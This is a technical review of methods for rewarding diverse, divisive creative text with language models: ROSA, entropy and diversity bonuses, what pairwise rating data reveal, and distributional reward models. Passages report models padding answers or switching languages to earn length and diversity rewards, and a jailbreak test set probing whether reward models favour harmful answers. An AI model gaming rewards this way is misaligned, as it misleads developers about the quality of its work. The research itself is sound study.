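The one-hot assumption leaves out texts that everybody finds fairly good. If both of the equal groups rate such a text, M, at 0.6, the mean rating is 0.5 for P and Q and 0.6 for M, so a policy that maximizes the mean always writes M. The 90% quantile is 1 for P and Q and 0.6 for M. Rewarding this quantile eliminates the compromise, but a policy that always writes P is optimal, and under that policy half the readers never get anything they like.

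If each reader sees two drafts and keeps the better one, an even mix of P and Q does much better. A reader gets at least one suitable draft with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the mix scores 0.75. Adding some M helps a little more. If the policy writes P and Q with probability p each and M the rest of the time, the expected score is

1 − 0.4(1 − p)² − 0.6p².

This reaches its maximum of 0.76 at p = 0.4, when the policy writes 40% P, 40% Q and 20% M. Including M helps because a reader who would otherwise see two unsuitable drafts sometimes gets a tolerable one.

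| Policy | Mean rating of one draft | Average 90% quantile | Average rating when each reader picks from two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always M | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always P | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half P, half Q | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 40% P, 40% Q, 20% M | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The second and third policies get the same quantile score, although one serves half the audience and the other serves everyone much of the time, a difference that appears only when readers choose.

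Readers also have to choose well. If a reader shown both P and Q picks the suitable one with probability a, the even mix scores 0.25 + 0.5a. It beats M only if a is above 0.7, even before counting the effort of reading two drafts. If an editor picks one draft for everybody, the advantage disappears, since no single text has a mean rating above 0.6. If the developer already knows each reader's taste, one draft is enough, because the policy can write P for one group and Q for the other.

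The even mix falls short of a perfect score because the drafts are independent, so half the time they are both P or both Q. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) show in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* that this problem grows quickly. With five kinds of solution, five independent drafts from a perfectly even policy cover all five only 3.84% of the time. They train five policies together and take one output from each. On Sudoku puzzles, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in five from 74.2% to 80.3%, and in 44% of cases exactly one of the five policies solved the puzzle. This test used checkable answers and no human readers. In the P and Q example, two specialized policies, one for P and one for Q, would give every reader a suitable draft and score a perfect 1.

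*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about film recommendations. Suppose a viewer wants romance 70% of the time and action the other 30%. If every film on the list counts toward the score, the best list contains only romances. If the viewer watches just the best film, extra romances soon add little, so it becomes worth including action films. The best mix depends on how film quality varies. If quality follows an exponential distribution, where exceptional films are always possible, a long list should be about 70% romance. If quality is spread evenly between fixed limits, the share is closer to 60%. Rating scales also have fixed limits, which may favor more variety than the 70/30 split suggests.

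Using ROSA requires knowing which readers like which texts. P and Q have identical rating distributions, half 1s and half 0s. Those distributions would be the same if half the readers loved both texts and the rest disliked both, but the even mix would then score 0.5 instead of 0.75. A distributional reward model that predicts each text's ratings separately can't distinguish these two cases, however accurate it is.

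### What the ROSA experiments tested

GX-Chen and colleagues did not use human readers or creative text in any of their experiments. They built the reward functions themselves, so they knew exactly how the preferences differed.

The experiment most like the P and Q example trained a tiny language model to continue a list of whole numbers. One reward function gave +1 if every new number matched the last number in the prompt in being odd or even, −1 if none did, and 0 otherwise. The other gave the opposite rewards. The two always average to zero, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, and multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus couldn't help. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of list, satisfying a given preference about half the time with one attempt and more often with several. This shows how averaging can destroy a training signal, but it is an extreme case, because real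 readers rarely have perfectly opposite tastes and the average usually retains some information.

A more realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Four equally weighted reward functions each gave a 1 only if the answer was correct and its length fell in a certain range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall.

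Answers that differ according to a reward function don't always differ in ways a reader would value. The paper prints two of the trained model's answers to the same short problem, one of 196 characters and one of 4,245. The long answer satisfies the length rule mainly by padding, working through the same calculation several times and repeatedly explaining what complex numbers are good for. A policy trained on imperfect models of different readers might learn similar shortcuts.

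The third large experiment concerned reward-model uncertainty. Each MATH problem had eight automated judges that accepted only answers matching their own target, and some of the targets were wrong. The learner had no information about which judges were correct. Whether six, three or one of the eight were correct, ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods. Models trained with ROSA also did better on AIME 2025, a competition exam not used in training, when they could make several attempts.

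The advantage over the pessimistic methods is less impressive than it sounds. One of them used the lowest of the eight judges' scores. The wrong judges always give a correct answer 0, so this reward is always zero and the policy can't learn from it. The other subtracted the standard deviation from the mean. With three correct judges, a correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores below zero, lower than an answer that every judge rejects. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative. It suggests that covering several plausible answers helps when judges are unreliable, provided that the user can recognize the right one.

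### Entropy and diversity bonuses

Developers can also reward variety directly. An entropy bonus adds β · H(π) to the expected reward, where

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Entropy is zero when the policy always writes the same text, and highest when all texts are equally likely. The best policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(s(y)/β). GX-Chen and colleagues object that this policy still gives bad texts some probability, and that a more random policy can outrank one with a higher average reward.

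The first problem is serious for language because there are far more bad texts than good ones. With mean ratings as rewards and β = 0.1, the bonus gives M 58% of the output and P and Q 21% each. If there are also a thousand texts that nobody likes, each is rare, but together they make up 59% of the output. Halving β to 0.05 cuts their share to less than 1% but raises M's to 78%. A KL penalty largely avoids the bad texts because a competent reference model rarely writes them.

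An entropy bonus on mean ratings also does not account for disagreement between readers. Nishimori and colleagues compare an option that always gives a reward of 2 with a risky one that averages 1. When the risky option gives 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, the best ReMax policy for two attempts chooses it about 31% of the time. If its reward can never exceed 2, ReMax never chooses it. A policy trained with the entropy bonus chooses the risky option equally often in both cases because its average reward is the same.

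The main advantage of an entropy bonus is that it needs no data beyond the original reward. It can also work well when a task has many good answers. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), the bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many possible solutions, but hurt them on a set of MATH problems. The paper concludes that the bonus increases diversity but reduces correctness somewhat. Fiction has even more acceptable answers than Countdown, so the bonus might help more there, but these tests did not involve readers.

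A diversity bonus uses a measure of how different the texts are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each output's reward by its average difference from the other outputs for the same prompt. They use a classifier to determine whether two outputs mean essentially the same thing. If two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two each use a different idea, each "bug" joke keeps two thirds of its reward and the others keep all of theirs.

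Rewarding good drafts for being distinctive can reward a policy for getting worse. Suppose eight drafts include k copies of one good text and the rest are worthless. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the total reward is k(8 − k)/7, so seven good copies earn 1.0 and four earn about 2.3. Replacing three good drafts with bad ones more than doubles the reward because the remaining good ones count as more distinctive.

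In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) score a set of drafts as a whole, multiplying its average reward by a measure of its diversity. Suppose diversity is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of drafts, texts A and B are each worth 1, and text C is worth 0. The set A, A, B, B scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Replacing one B with the worthless C raises the score to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Hamid and colleagues see some value in this during training, because giving every draft in a set the same credit encourages unusual attempts that don't yet succeed. Their policies solved more tasks in simulated grid worlds and reached more solutions when they had several attempts.

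Practical results are better than these examples might suggest. On competition mathematics, Li and colleagues' method raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for a smaller model and 1.9 for a larger one. With 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points. If training had replaced good answers with bad ones, single-attempt accuracy should have fallen. Li and colleagues also report gains in writing, as judged by language models. *Poly-EPO* (2026) compared a bonus for whole sets of outputs with a bonus for individual outputs on mathematics problems. With either bonus, the model solved more problems than with ordinary training for much of the run, and the set bonus's advantage grew with the number of attempts.

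How difference is measured affects what the model learns to vary. When Li and colleagues counted unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the mathematics model often earned the bonus by switching languages or reflecting on how hard the problem was. A classifier for stories would have to recognize the differences in plot, voice or humor that readers care about and ignore changes to names and settings.

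*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes a way to get variety without measuring differences between texts. Its method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, raises the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. To make good text y as likely as a more common good text z, the adjusted reward for y is

r(z) + β · log(π₀(z) / π₀(y)).

The rarer y is to begin with, the larger the increase, so the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the good outputs. If a developer counted a text as good when its 90% quantile is high, the policy would write many different stories that some people love, but they might all appeal to the same people.

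Diversity bonuses also suit readers who value novelty for its own sake. If there are ten groups of readers and each has one favorite story, the best policy under ROSA repeats the same ten stories. Even if a group loves thousands of stories equally, ROSA gives the same score to writing all of them as to repeating one. Repetition may be fine for a reader who visits once, but someone who asks for a bedtime story every night wants a new one, and a rating of a single story doesn't measure that preference.

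## What rating data can and cannot reveal about disagreement

The calculations so far assumed that the developer knew how every reader would rate every story. Real developers have only a sample of judgments, often pairwise choices with no record of who made them. Such data can rank stories, but they can't show how many readers would love one.

### How pairwise training counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when readers differ and the data don't identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count of text a as

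BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b),

where N is the number of texts and p(a, b) is the share of readers who choose a over b. A text compared with itself counts as one half. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Theorem 3.1 says that the learned scores put texts in the same order as their Borda counts. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a reward model flexible enough to give any text any score.

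The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each text's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its win rates in the data. Raising a text's score raises its predicted total, so a text that wins more often must have a higher score.

The paper gives an example with three texts.

| Text | Ratings | Mean | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 from 60% of readers, 0 from 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
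| Second | 3 from 90%, 1 from 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2 from everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The first text has more than twice the mean rating of the second, and 60% of readers prefer it to either of the other two. The reward model still ranks the second text highest, because 90% of readers choose it over the third, and choosing a text rated 3 over one rated 2 counts as much as choosing a text rated 10 over one rated 2.

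Proposition 3.5 in the same paper explains the pattern more generally:

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))].

Here u(a, z) is reader z's rating of text a, and F_z converts that rating into a percentile among all the ratings the same reader would give. Suppose a reader's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A 5 is at the 50th percentile, a 7 at the 84th and a 9 at the 98th, so going from 5 to 7 adds 34 percentile points, but going from 7 to 9 adds only 14. The gaps between very low ratings shrink in the same way. This is typical, but a reader who gives mostly 9s and 10s would have many percentile points between those two ratings.

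Percentiles have an advantage over raw ratings because they make scores from generous and strict readers comparable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Theorem 3.2 guarantees that pairwise training ranks texts by their mean rating if readers' departures from the mean follow the same distribution for every text, except for some unusual distributions. That is a poor assumption for fiction or comedy, where some works divide readers much more than others.

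The ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In one of their examples, with two equally common types of reader, raising a third text's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. The researchers also estimated preferences from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20% of the questions, changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking.

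Training on anonymous labels may do only modest harm when the goal is only to find the mean preference. Shirali and colleagues relabeled a chatbot dataset with the choices of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the true average preference in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a method that used labels from every type.

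### Different populations, identical data

Sometimes anonymous comparisons can't even show which of two stories has the higher mean rating. Suppose half of readers rate story E three points higher than story D, and the other half rate it one point lower, so E's mean is one point higher. In a second population, half rate E one point higher and half rate it three points lower, so D's mean is one point higher. If readers always choose the story they rate higher, both populations split 50–50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the means from such data.

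Comparison data also cannot reveal what share of readers have a given story as their favorite. Suppose one reader ranks three stories E, D, F and another ranks them F, D, E, so D is nobody's favorite. If the rankings are instead D, E, F and F, E, D, then D is one reader's favorite. The two readers disagree about every pair of stories in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules that give a text points for its position in each reader's ranking, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it can be calculated from anonymous comparisons. Such comparisons therefore can't be used to calculate how many readers rank a text first or in their top three, which is the closest equivalent of delight probability for rankings. Asking each reader to rank all three stories would settle the example above. *Open Problems in Differentiable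 Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument for collecting ternary or otherwise richer feedback when groups of people have different preferences.

Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for variance (Proposition 5.2). Even with unlimited data, no M-estimator can reliably recover from anonymous comparisons how much readers vary in the reward they assign to one text relative to another. An M-estimator is any method that minimizes a sum of losses, one for each data point. Examples include maximum likelihood, least squares and most methods for training reward models.

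An anonymous comparison has two possible results, so the loss for a given pair can take only two values. The average loss then depends only on how often each result occurs. Two populations with the same win rates for every pair must therefore lead to the same estimate, however much their variances differ. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses the term "conditional preference distribution" for the information that such data do contain.

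Some reward models, including those Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predict a spread of scores for each text from anonymous comparisons. They can do this only with added assumptions, for example that each text's scores follow a bell curve and that a reader's score for one text is independent of the same reader's score for another. The predicted spread may still be useful, but it partly depends on those assumptions.

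### Asking the same reader twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between two stories can have at least three causes. Every reader may waver between the stories, readers may form two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or readers may have no preference and answer at random because the form requires a choice. A developer might treat the first case as noise, but the second is a reason to write different stories for different people.

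A developer can identify the settled camps by asking each reader the same question more than once. Suppose half of readers choose story E 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two readers picked at random disagree 50% of the time, but one reader asked twice gives conflicting answers only 18% of the time. If every reader wavers, choosing E half the time, both rates are 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that persistent disagreement, measured from 0 to 1, equals twice the gap between these rates. It is 0.64 for the two camps and 0 for the waverers. It is also 0 for readers with no preference, so a developer needs a "no preference" button to tell them apart from the waverers.

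Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance in rewards. Let J₁ be the chance that a random reader picks E both times, and J₂ the chance that the reader picks E and then D. Their formula is

V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(d)²,

where d is the average difference in reward between the stories and σ′ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. The numerator is the variance, across readers, of the chance of picking E. The denominator converts it to the reward scale.

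For the two camps, J₁ is 0.41 and J₂ is 0.09, so the numerator is 0.16. The slope at d = 0 is one quarter, which gives V = 2.56, while the true variance is about 4.8. This estimate is still much better than none, but the conversion is a first-order approximation that works well when readers differ a little, so it is least accurate for the divisive works that matter most here.

The two labels can concern different pairs of stories. Shirali and colleagues train a model on any two choices by the same person, then use it to predict how someone would answer the same question twice. This avoids actually asking twice, which could make people's tastes look more settled than they are because they may remember their first answer and repeat it.

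Estimating disagreement for one particular pair takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues' simplest estimator is too low by 1/n on average when n single labels split evenly, or 0.1 with ten labels. Their worst-case guarantee of an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 repeated pairs of labels and 14,000 single ones. Under the usual normal approximation, about 400 repeated pairs would be enough, but even that is far too many for two stories, so a developer would have to pool data across many stories. The paper's tests used only simulated readers.

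Two answers per person may not be enough to recover the mean. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank options by average reward. This number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages, so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of repeats. No method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, and a simple method that averages each person's estimated preference can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ².

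Their lower bound shows what can be learned from repeated answers by the same reader. Let p be a reader's chance of choosing one option over another. With d answers per reader, the chance of any particular sequence of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The data therefore determine only the first d moments of p across readers, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. One answer per reader gives the mean of p, and a second adds the variance. The reward difference is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial, so two populations can have the same first d moments but opposite rankings of the two options.

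Aiyer and Shao's result is about means, but the same reasoning suggests that delight is harder to measure. Counting readers above a threshold requires a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and polynomials approximate a jump badly. With only a few answers from each person, we can't tell whether someone is just above or just below the threshold. Real datasets also have few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbot responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

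### Why the upper tail needs ratings

Even a complete record of each reader's comparisons wouldn't reveal how high that reader's scores are overall, because adding five points to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices. The added points raise every text's mean equally, so they don't affect which text has the highest mean, but they can change which text has the highest upper quantile.

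Suppose Ana scores story D at 2 and E at 0, while Ben scores D at 0 and E at 3. If stories are ranked by their highest score, E wins by 3 to 2. Adding 5 to both of Ana's scores would make D win by 7 to 5, although her choices between the stories would be the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of readers' rewards avoid this ambiguity. They conclude that the average is the natural target for pairwise data. An upper quantile isn't a weighted sum, so a developer who wants to reward one has to decide how Ana's scale relates to Ben's.

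Absolute ratings put readers' judgments on a common scale. If ten readers rate the same story from 1 to 10, a developer can see, for example, that three gave it a 10 and seven gave it a 5. Fitting a model to such scores by least squares also recovers the mean, which isn't guaranteed with anonymous comparisons. However, people may use the scale differently, and their ratings may vary from day to day. If stable tastes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and daily variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8. An upper quantile calculated from these ratings is somewhat too high as an estimate for stable tastes, and repeat ratings from some of the readers would show by how much.

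### Ten readers and a thousand stories

Suppose 10% of readers would love a story. The chance that a panel of ten includes none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a panel of 25, the size that *Artificial Hivemind* used, the chance is 7%. Small panels can also underestimate high quantiles. If 15% of readers would give a story a 10, its true 90% quantile is 10, but a panel of ten will show this only if it includes at least two of those readers, which happens 46% of the time.

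Small panels can also make a story look more popular than it is, especially when a developer picks the highest-rated of many stories. Suppose each of 1,000 stories would delight exactly 10% of readers, and ten panelists rate each one. The chance that five or more panelists love a given story is about 0.16%, so one or two of the 1,000 should reach that level by luck. The winner would appear to delight at least half its readers, but a new panel of ten would include only one enthusiast on average.

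Real stories differ, so selection isn't always useless. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 stories would each delight 40% of readers and the other 990 would each delight 10%. On average, about 3.7 of the exceptional stories and 1.6 of the ordinary ones would get five or more enthusiasts. Most of the selected stories would be exceptional, but about six of the ten exceptional ones would be missed.

Larger panels improve precision only slowly. With 100 readers per story, an estimate that a story delights 10% of readers still has a standard error of three percentage points. A developer needs nearly 700 readers per story to reliably distinguish one that delights 10% of readers from one that delights 15%.

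Even with only one rating per story, a reward model trained on thousands of stories can learn that a certain kind of story gets both 10s and 1s. But checking its prediction for a particular story still requires ratings from many readers.

### Correcting for luck

Shrinkage moves each estimate toward the average for similar works, and further when there are fewer ratings. Suppose the true share of readers who love a story averages 10% across stories, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. A standard Bayesian calculation then adds 20 imaginary readers to each panel, two of whom love the story. If k of n real readers love it, the estimate becomes (k + 2) / (n + 20). A story that five of ten readers love gets an estimate of 23% instead of 50%, and a story that none of the ten love gets 7% instead of 0%.

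Shrinkage doesn't change the order of stories rated by panels of the same size, but it can when panel sizes differ. If three of five readers love one story and 12 of 25 love another, the first has the higher raw share (60% against 48%), but the shrunken estimates are 20% and 31%.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the stories really differ. With panels of ten, the observed shares would have a standard deviation of 9.5 points from chance alone. In the example above, real differences between stories raise it to 11.3 points. If a developer found a standard deviation of only 9.5 points, there would be no evidence that the stories differed, and every estimate should move almost all the way to 10%.

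New raters can check the stories that did well the first time. In the example with ten exceptional stories, the developer could keep every story that at least three of its ten readers loved. That leaves about 78 stories, including eight of the exceptional ones. A hundred new readers then rate each of these, and the developer keeps those that at least 25 love. Ordinary stories almost never pass this second test, and exceptional ones almost always do. This takes about 18,000 ratings in total, compared with 100,000 if 100 readers rated every story. The final estimates should use only the new ratings, because the developer chose the stories partly for their luck in the first round.

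Training a policy against a reward model involves the same kind of selection on a larger scale, so it can favor texts that the reward model overrates because of an unusual panel. The developer can detect this by having a held-out panel, made up of readers whose ratings were never used for training, rate new outputs from the finished policy. But if the developer repeatedly uses the held-out panel's scores to choose between training runs, the winning run's scores will again be partly luck. A held-out panel also can't correct for recruiting the wrong readers.

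### What a dataset should record

A developer who wants to study disagreement should keep a pseudonymous ID for each reader. The IDs show which readers love which stories, information that the ROSA objective requires. They also help separate generous raters from enthusiastic ones if each person rates many works and the panels overlap. Some readers should judge the same work twice, with enough time in between to forget their first answer.

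The dataset should contain every score, because three 10s and seven 5s can't be recovered from their mean of 6.5. For comparisons, it should also record when a reader had no preference and how the developer chose the alternatives.

In a December 2024 forum thread, *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, the writer Gwern said that many datasets used for tuning models seemed to throw out rater information as unnecessary. Gwern had asked the developer of a major new image generator how much of the variation in its ratings came from individual taste. The developer didn't know, and wasn't sure whether the company was keeping the data needed to find out. A senior person at a language-model company gave a similar answer the next night.

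Two conversations and an impression are weak evidence, and neither person confirmed that their company had deleted anything. But Gwern's question is a good one, because the answer limits how well any model can do without personalization. When another participant in the thread suggested hiring professional editors to judge quality, Gwern replied that changing the raters doesn't help if a developer still combines their tastes into one score. A company could use rater IDs to test that claim on ratings it has already paid for, but it can't reconstruct the IDs once they are gone.

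## Experiments on predicting the distribution of ratings

A story that the policy has just written has no ratings, so a distributional reward model is used to predict how its ratings would be spread. Researchers have built such models for photographs and chatbot responses. They predict the average rating fairly well but predict how much raters disagree much less well, which is a problem for any objective that rewards the upper tail of the ratings.

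### Histograms for photographs

In an early experiment, *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) trained image classifiers to predict the whole histogram of ratings for a photograph. Its main dataset, AVA, contains about 255,000 photographs from online contests. On average, about 200 amateur photographers rated each one from 1 to 10.

The network outputs ten probabilities, one for each rating. Training minimizes a version of the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted histogram into the real one. If F(k) is the real share of ratings at or below k, and F̂(k) is the predicted share, the distance is

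((1/10) Σₖ |F(k) − F̂(k)|²)^(1/2), for k from 1 to 10.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone gives a photograph a 10, cross-entropy penalizes a confident prediction of 9 as much as a confident prediction of 1. The earth mover's distance is three times as large for the prediction of 1 as for the prediction of 9.

On test photographs, the best network's predicted means had a correlation of 0.64 with the real means, but for standard deviations the correlation was only 0.23. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 40% of the variation in means and 5% of the variation in standard deviations (the squares of the correlations). The limited number of raters probably explains little of the difference. With 200 raters, a measured standard deviation of 1.4 is typically off by about 0.07, while the paper's example photographs have standard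 deviations from 1.04 to 2.15.

This weakness could defeat the purpose of an upper-quantile reward. For AVA photographs with mean ratings between 2 and 8, the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, whose 90% quantile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. If a model predicts nearly the same standard deviation for every photograph, ranking by the predicted quantile gives almost the same order as ranking by the predicted mean. A developer could then believe that training was rewarding enthusiasm when it was rewarding average appeal.

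Talebi and Milanfar got better results on TID2013, a set of 3,000 deliberately distorted images, with correlations of 0.94 for means and 0.54 for standard deviations. But those images differ in faults such as blur and noise, not in artistic appeal. The dataset also gives only a mean and standard deviation for each image, so the researchers had to approximate the rating histograms.

### Learning a spread from comparisons

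Developers of language models often have comparisons instead of ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed Distributional Preference Learning to estimate a distribution of scores from them. In its mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a person chooses response a over response b, the loss is

−log Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

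where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a's mean is one point higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a will win 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it predicts only 64%. The model can therefore learn a wide spread for responses whose results are less predictable than their means suggest.

Pairwise comparisons teach a model about spread only indirectly. When two responses have equal means, the predicted win rate is 50% whatever their standard deviations, so the comparison provides no training signal for the standard deviations. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed unit and a developer can't read them as ratings.

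The categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two peaks, which a single bell curve can't. Both versions assume that the scores of two responses vary independently.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which criterion they had used. The disagreement it had to detect therefore came mainly from the two sets of instructions, not from differences in readers' tastes.

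Siththaranjan and colleagues measured explained variance, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²]).

| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both models when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, so both detected the hidden difference. But the models left different amounts of variance unexplained for the same helpfulness labels, 11% in one and 37% in the other. Explained variance can help a developer compare datasets using one type of model, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much people disagree.

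The researchers also tested whether the predicted spread could make a reward model more cautious. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of prompts. When the distributional models scored answers by the mean, the rates were higher, at 30.5% for the mean-and-variance model and 32.1% for the categorical one. Scoring by the 0.01 quantile instead cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points for the mean-and-variance model and didn't change for the categorical one.

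The same example shows why scoring answers by an upper quantile could be dangerous. The prompt asked for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer both a higher mean and a wider spread than the safe refusal. Scoring by the 0.99 quantile would put the harmful answer even further ahead.

### Learning quantiles from scores

The Quantile Reward Model, which Dorka proposed in 2024, learns from numerical scores. It uses the pinball loss, whose minimum is at a chosen quantile. For level τ, predicted quantile q and actual score y, the loss is

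τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one point too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is a point too high. Story B received three 10s and seven 5s. Predicting 5 gives a loss of 0.9 × 5 for each of the 10s, or 13.5 in total. Predicting 10 gives a loss of 0.1 × 5 for each of the 5s, or 3.5 in total. The loss is lowest at 10, which is B's 90% quantile.

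Dorka built the model on features from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and code style, 19 separate linear models predict the quantiles from 5% to 95%. A small neural network called a gating network then reads the prompt and gives each attribute m a weight gₘ, with the weights adding up to 1. The final quantiles are weighted averages:

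Q(τ) = Σₘ gₘ · Qₘ(τ).

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although the paper calls the result one. Suppose one attribute is certain to score 0, another is certain to score 1, and they have equal weights. A mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, so the two peaks disappear and the 90% quantile is 0.5 instead of 1.

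Averaging quantiles across attributes can also make readers seem to disagree about a story's overall quality when they don't. Suppose half of a story's readers give it 1 for humor and 0 for clarity, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every reader's overall score is 0.5. But each attribute's quantiles are 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half, so the averaged quantiles are too, and the story looks divisive. Averaging quantiles works when the readers who rate one attribute highest also rate the others highest.

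RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two responses. The Quantile Reward Model scored 91.2 on it, and ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that predicting a distribution helps the model handle conflicting labels. That is possible, but the gap is small. The benchmark also used only the mean of each predicted distribution, so it didn't test whether the spread was accurate.

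The predicted spread may not reflect disagreement between readers. Dorka doesn't train on several conflicting labels for the same response, leaving that to future work, so the model learns how scores vary between responses with similar features. If two similar essays score 0.2 and 0.8, the model predicts a wide spread for both. The raters may have had different tastes, or one essay may contain a mistake that the features don't capture. One of the eight datasets, CodeUltraFeedback, contains a language model's judgments, so some scores didn't come from people.

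Fitting the quantiles separately can also produce contradictory predictions, such as a 90% quantile that is lower than the 85% quantile. This is known as crossing, and Dorka doesn't report how often it happened. Developers can fix crossing by sorting the predictions, or avoid it by predicting the gaps between neighboring quantiles and requiring every gap to be at least zero. Neither remedy makes the predicted spread more accurate if the labels don't contain the right information.

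Dorka also used the model to train two chatbot policies. One maximized the mean of the predicted distribution. The other maximized the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted quantiles, where r is the reward and λ is positive, so low scores counted heavily. The second, risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles between 5% and 25% than the first, and a similar mean. This suggests that training a policy on a predicted distribution is practical. But Dorka evaluated the policies with the same reward model used to train them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer bad answers.

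### Several annotators for each response

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement between real annotators in two datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

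The researchers examined samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, and some pairs had more than one cause. The most common cause was length and detail, which affected 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%, respectively. In one case, annotators disagreed about two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". A model trained on ordinary chatbot data may therefore learn more about disagreements over length than about differences in literary taste.

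Zhang and colleagues trained a new mean-and-variance model to predict the share of annotators who would choose each answer. A score difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These cutoffs give the scores a fixed unit, which Distributional Preference Learning lacks. The model also allows one person's scores for two similar responses to rise and fall together. With correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

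σₐ² + σ_b² − 2ρσₐσ_b.

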